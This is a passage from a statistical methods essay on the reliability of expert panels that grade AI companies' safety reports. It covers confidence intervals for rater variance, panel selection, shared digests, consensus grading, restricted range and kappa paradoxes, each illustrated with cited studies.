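Even if an analyst could observe each rater's severity exactly, the variance of severity within the panel would differ from the variance among all acceptable raters, because the panel might happen to include one very harsh rater, or none. If severities are normally distributed, the sum of their squared deviations from the panel's average, divided by the variance among all acceptable raters, follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of raters minus one.

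With seven raters, the sum of squares is six times the estimated variance. Divided by the true variance, it follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, so the result falls between 1.237 and 14.449 in 95% of samples. The 95% interval for the true variance therefore runs from 6 / 14.449 = 0.42 to 6 / 1.237 = 4.85 times the estimate.

| Raters | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit |
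|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 4.85 |
| 15 | 0.54 | 2.49 |
| 31 | 0.64 | 1.79 |

In the invented example, three raters gave a rater variance of 0.83, so the interval runs from about 0.23 to 33. The upper limit is impossible, since grades from 0 to 10 can't have a variance above 25. This uncertainty alone means the absolute coefficient for one rater, which was 0.73, could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.82, but it doesn't affect the relative coefficient.

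Grading more reports won't narrow these intervals, because the table already assumes that the analyst knows each rater's severity exactly. Jafari and colleagues call their pooled reliability of 0.269 stable because its confidence interval is narrow, from 0.245 to 0.293. But their thousands of grades came from three psychiatrists, whose average grades had a variance of 0.08. The chi-squared calculation gives an interval of 0.02 to 3.3 for the variance among psychiatrists in general, and the largest variance possible on a five-point scale is 4. Their confidence interval seems to describe how the reliability would vary if the same three people graded other replies, but it could be very different with three other psychiatrists.

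The same problem affects any source of variance with few members. Reed and colleagues graded three reports, so an estimate of report variance from their data would be just as imprecise. Hesselberg and colleagues collected more than 134,000 grant reviews, but from only four funders. Differences between funders seemed to explain 17.0% of the variance in disagreement. When Hesselberg and colleagues left out Kavli, a funder with a pool of twelve reviewers, the figure fell to 0.5%.

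Leaving out one rater at a time is an equally simple check for a panel. In the invented example, the rater variance is 0.42 without C, 0.17 without A and 1.92 without B. Removing B more than doubles the estimate, even though B's severity is exactly average.

Another option is the bootstrap, which draws samples from the data with replacement and repeats the analysis on each. The analyst has to draw raters, keeping all of each rater's grades together. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) did this with ten raters who judged steps in chemical syntheses, and also checked whether the result depended on any one of them. The bootstrap works badly with three raters, because one sample in nine consists of the same person three times and the average rater variance across the samples is a third too small.

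A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, a distribution describing which rater variances were plausible before anyone graded a report. Suppose an earlier project with eleven similar raters found a severity variance of 0.5. That project adds ten degrees of freedom to the new panel's two, and the combined estimate is (10 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.83) / 12 = 0.56. The interval narrows to 0.29 to 1.5, but nearly all of that precision comes from the earlier project, so the interval is reliable only to the extent that the two groups of raters are alike.

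An analyst with no earlier project to draw on can use a weaker prior that makes absurd values unlikely, such as one that gives the standard deviation of severity a 5% chance of exceeding 2 grade points. With three raters, even a weak prior will largely determine the upper limit, so it makes sense to publish the results under two or three priors to show how much they depend on the choice.

### Which experts does a chosen panel represent?

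The Future of Life Institute chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. The second condition presumably excludes most people who have written an AI company's evaluation report. Those people might grade more leniently, because they know how little time the writers had, or more strictly, because they know what such reports leave out. The panel's average grade is evidence of how independent academics and advocates see the companies, but it is weak evidence of how practitioners would see them.

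Selection also distorts the variance. Suppose severities in a field have a variance of 1. If an organiser who wants a balanced panel picks raters at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of severity, the variance among them is 1.64. If the organiser picks three like-minded colleagues at the 40th, 50th and 60th percentiles, it is 0.06. The chi-squared interval accounts only for chance in random sampling, so it doesn't correct for either choice.

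Sometimes the raters on a panel don't all come from one population. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) analysed physics exams scored by five raters, four people and GPT-4o. It treated raters as random, with the people representing a larger population of qualified raters. GPT-4o isn't a member of that population, so the five-rater coefficient mixes the differences among human graders with the difference between them and the model. The study also reports coefficients for the humans alone, which are easier to interpret.

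Treating raters as fixed avoids the question of which population they represent. It's reasonable if the named panel is the only one that will ever grade and the organiser claims nothing about other experts. There is then no population variance to estimate, and the organiser can list each rater's severity. A committee with a legal duty to certify evaluation reports might qualify while its membership stays the same. The institute's panel probably doesn't, since its membership changes between editions and readers compare the editions.

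An organiser who wants random raters can list everyone who would be acceptable, draw names at random from each specialism, and record who declines. Seven raters chosen this way would still give an imprecise estimate, but readers would know which population of raters it describes.

### Specialists who grade different domains

Not all of the institute's reviewers graded every domain. The institute reports Existential Safety as the industry's weakest domain, with a top grade of D+ and an F for six of the nine companies. That may well be true, but the same pattern could appear if the reviewers in this domain were harsher than those in Information Sharing, where the top grade was a B+. The two explanations are confounded because the reviewers change along with the domain, so the published averages can't separate them.

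Rankings within a domain are safer, because severity cancels out if the same reviewers grade every company. This also protects the overall ranking, except where grades are already at F and can't go lower. But domains with widely spread grades have more influence on the overall ranking, even when they count equally in the average. Information Sharing and Existential Safety have equal weight, but grades range from B+ to D− (2.6 grade points) in the first and from D+ to F (1.3) in the second. Part of that difference could come from how each group of specialists uses the scale.

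Trends between editions can also reflect changes in the panel. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, joined for the Summer 2026 edition. If a domain had three reviewers and a newcomer graded every company one point lower than they did, each company's average would fall by 0.25 points, most of a letter step, even if its practices and the other reviewers' opinions stayed the same. A uniform shift like this couldn't explain why Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but a newcomer with a different framework could have contributed to those changes.

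The institute could recalculate each trend using only the reviewers who graded both editions. To compare domains, it needs some reviewers who grade more than one. It may already have them, in which case it could check the confidential grades to see whether Existential Safety still comes out lowest when the same person grades several domains.

### Reports that share only some of their raters

Between a crossed design and one in which every report has its own raters, severity cancels out only in part. Ten Hove and colleagues handle this by counting a fraction of the rater variance, *q*, as error in a ranking. If each report has *k* raters and two reports share *s* of them on average, then

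*q* = (1 / *k*) × (1 − *s* / *k*)

relative error variance = *q* × rater variance + residual variance / *k*

With the components from the invented example and three raters per report, the relative coefficient is 0.95 when two reports share all three raters, 0.93 when they share two, 0.91 when they share one and 0.89 when they share none. The last equals the absolute coefficient, because rater severity then counts fully as error. If some reports have more raters than others, *k* is the harmonic mean of the numbers of raters. For a report with one rater and a report with three, *k* is 1.5 rather than the arithmetic mean of 2, because a report with a single rater adds so much error.

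The formula assumes the variance components are known, but they are hard to estimate when raters score few reports in common. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed 449 chatbot answers, but only 82 were scored by more than one expert, and any two experts had between 11 and 22 answers in common. Experts agreed 74% of the time on whether an answer was free of hallucinations. At that rate, an estimate of the difference between two experts' pass rates from 11 shared answers would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a strict expert would be very hard to detect. The paper sensibly treats its agreement figures as exploratory and describes a flagged source as one that "a reviewer" distrusted.

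### Raters who rely on the same digest

The institute's staff gathered the evidence on each company into grading sheets that all the reviewers used. If a sheet omitted a company's bug bounty, every reviewer who relied on it would mark the company down. Because the reviewers would agree, the analysis would attribute the mistake to the company and count it as report variance.

Suppose real differences between reports have a variance of 1, errors in the digest add 0.5, and the residual variance is 0.5. With seven raters, the analyst would calculate a relative coefficient of 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5 / 7) = 0.95. But only 1 / 1.57, or 64%, of the variance in the average grades comes from real differences between reports, and adding more raters couldn't raise that share above 67%.

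A shared assumption has the same effect as a shared digest. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), language models rated political positions in regions with little data, and Krippendorff's alpha held at 0.86 as the panel grew from five models to nine. The paper notes that this is no evidence against a prior belief common to all nine, which a larger panel "would simply carry along". Human experts who trained in the same few laboratories could have a similar problem.

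The organiser can ask two people to compile digests separately, and give each digest to a random half of the raters. If the two halves differ about a report by more than expected from the residual variance, the digests are a likely cause. Checking a random sample of entries against the original documents takes less work, and outsiders can do it too because the institute publishes its grading sheets. Neither check detects a false statement in a company's own report, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

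Grading schemes can also share evidence. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected, though its own reviewers did all the scoring. If the two organisations rank companies' safety policies similarly, their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had worked independently.

A related mistake is to count repeated grades as if each came from a new rater. If six raters each grade a report on six occasions, the average grade still reflects the severity of only six raters, so the analyst should divide the rater variance by 6, not 36. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows how large the error can be. It measured language models with 36 prompt wordings, made by crossing two sets of six. An analysis that treated the wordings as 36 independent draws gave a coefficient of 0.629, and the correct one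 gave 0.257.

### Grades after a consensus meeting

If raters A, B and C meet and agree on grades of 7, 5, 4 and 2 for the four reports, the rater and residual components become zero and every reliability coefficient becomes 1. This happens however they reached agreement, so the coefficients are not evidence of quality. The relevant question for adjudicated grades, such as those of Reed and colleagues, is whether another panel would have agreed on the same grades.

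A meeting among raters may not make the final grade more reliable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which discussion among grant reviewers reduced their disagreement but did not make the final score more reliable. This can happen when the panel adopts the opinion of its most persuasive member. In the invented example, the panel's grades would then be as variable as a single rater's, with an absolute coefficient of 0.73, compared with 0.89 for the plain average of three independent grades.

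Meetings can still correct misreadings. An organiser who keeps the grades from before the meeting can estimate the original disagreement, but can't estimate the reliability of the consensus from the usual single panel. For that, two panels have to adjudicate some of the same reports separately, and the analyst treats each panel as one rater. The estimate would be rough because two panels are very few.

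### Reports that are too much alike

A reliability coefficient can be low because the reports are similar, even if the raters make only small errors. A study of mock grant review that used only top-quality proposals reported a reliability of zero. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) later took complete sets of applications to two American funders and recalculated reliability for only the best or only the worst proposals. The estimates were often zero, and more often for the best proposals than for the worst.

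A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose quality is normally distributed and both its variance and the residual variance are 1, so the relative coefficient for one reviewer is 0.50. Among the top 18% of proposals, the variance in quality is only 0.21, and the coefficient falls to 0.21 / 1.21 = 0.17, although the reviewers are no less accurate. With 25 such proposals and two reviewers, the estimated coefficient would be zero or negative about one time in five.

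According to *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, seven earlier studies found reliabilities between 0.00 and 0.50 for the combined ratings of several reviewers, but some of these studies covered only a restricted group of applications, such as the top 18%. A reanalysis of the full range of applications from two sources gave a reliability of about 0.6. Evaluation reports from the three or four leading AI companies are a similarly restricted group.

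Restricted range doesn't always explain much of the loss in reliability, and it can also be a convenient excuse for poor grading. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* estimates that it accounts for 13% of the reduction in reliability when supervisors rate employees for research on scales with several questions. On scales with a single question, it accounts for about 2%. The analysis found no effect for ratings made for administrative purposes.

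Residual variance helps to show whether a low generalizability coefficient comes from disagreement between raters or from scores bunched at one end of the scale. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a panel of AI models to judge conversations about emotional problems. One dimension had a coefficient of only 0.60, which they attribute to scores near the top of the scale rather than to low agreement. If so, the residual variance on that dimension should be no larger than on the others. A larger residual variance would mean that the judges disagreed.

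Adding a very different report can raise a low coefficient. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* found that its coefficient rose sharply when it added one more family of models, whose scores didn't overlap with the rest, but it reports that figure only as a sensitivity check. Adding weak reports is legitimate if raters will have to grade them in practice, but it won't make raters any better at telling good reports apart.

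### High agreement with a low kappa

Cohen's kappa has the same weakness when most items deserve the same verdict. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked scientists to judge individual criticisms from peer reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently judged whether each of 568 human-written criticisms was correct. They agreed on 84.7%, but kappa was only 0.12.

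Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 83% of the criticisms, because both scientists called nearly all of them correct. Kim and colleagues therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, an index that assumes much less chance agreement when one verdict is very common. The AC1 for the two scientists' verdicts is 0.81.

The published counts imply that both scientists called 470 criticisms correct and 11 incorrect, and disagreed about the other 87. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about one time in five. So 84.7% and 0.81 fairly describe how often the verdicts matched, but the 0.12 is more useful to a journal editor looking for incorrect criticisms.

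Kappa is undefined when every rating is the same. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which raters agreed about all 14 models. With perfect agreement, kappa is either 1 or undefined, so the zero presumably stands for a division by zero. Kappa would also be undefined for the seven STREAM criteria that no report met. Agreement that all three reports fail a criterion doesn't show whether raters would recognise a report that met it. The counts of each combination of verdicts are more informative than any single index, and they need only four cells for two raters and two possible verdicts.

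### Reports that are harder to grade

The crossed model assumes the same residual variance for every report. In the invented example, the estimate was 0.67, but the raters disagreed only on reports 2 and 3. If that pattern were real, 0.67 would be too high for reports 1 and 4 and too low for reports 2 and 3, but four reports are too few to tell whether it is.

Suppose half the reports are short, with a residual variance of 0.2, and half are long, with a residual variance of 1.8. The model would estimate about 1.0 for both. For an average of three raters, that gives a standard error from the residual of 0.58 grade points, but the true values are 0.26 for a short report and 0.77 for a long one. An organiser who relied on 0.58 would assign too many raters to the short reports and be too confident about the long ones. A long report would need nine times as many raters as a short one to reach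 the same precision.

In essay marking, reliability can differ between groups of writers. Gui summarises a study by Wilson and colleagues in which a reliability of 0.90 required two prompts per genre for most writers but four or five for struggling writers. American testing standards require separate standard errors at several score levels unless there is evidence that the standard error is the same at every level. Grant review researchers have been slower to report such differences. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, complain that most studies give only an average for all proposals, although reliability can vary with the discipline or the sum requested.

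*Assessing inter-rater reliability with heterogeneous variance components models* (2022) proposes letting the variance components depend on characteristics of the applications. For evaluation reports, these could be length, the type of test or how much of the evidence is in appendices. Estimating a separate residual variance for every report isn't practical, because with three raters each estimate would have only about two degrees of freedom. An organiser with fewer than a dozen reports can do little more than compare two broad groups, preferably chosen before the grading starts.

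### Simulating grades without the effect

A small study can produce a large variance share for an effect that doesn't exist. An analyst can find out how large by simulating grades without the effect and analysing them exactly like the real ones.

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight AI models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five prompt formats, which correspond to raters. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the format. Hung then simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one set of preferences that determined its answers in every format. The format-dependent share should have been zero, but it averaged 27.8%, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%. The real share is far above this simulated floor, so chance and the design can't explain most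 of it. Hung had committed in advance to reporting the floor beside the main result, a practice that would suit grading studies.

Some doubts about the 87.6% remain despite the simulation. The analysis needed a complete table, and three of the eight models had too many gaps, so the figure covers only the other five. Hung also standardised the scores for each model and format, which forced some components to be exactly zero. An organiser who converts each rater's grades to the same average and spread will likewise find no rater variance, even if the raters differ greatly in severity.

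In the invented panel, the rater component is 0.83 and the residual 0.67, so severity seems to account for 56% of the disagreement between raters. The effect of chance on this figure can be calculated without a simulation. If the three raters were equally strict and the residuals were normally distributed, 5% of studies this small would give a figure above 51%, and about 42% would show some rater variance. The observed figure is just high enough to be hard to dismiss as luck, but its size remains very uncertain.

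Simulation is needed because real grades come in levels, have gaps, and often come from different numbers of raters. The simulated grades should share these features. For example, to test whether a rater-by-report interaction is an artefact of the scale, the analyst can simulate raters who differ only in severity and record their grades on STREAM's three levels. Any interaction that appears comes from the scale or from chance. The analyst can also simulate a suspected problem, such as errors in a shared digest, to see how much of the reported reliability it could produce.
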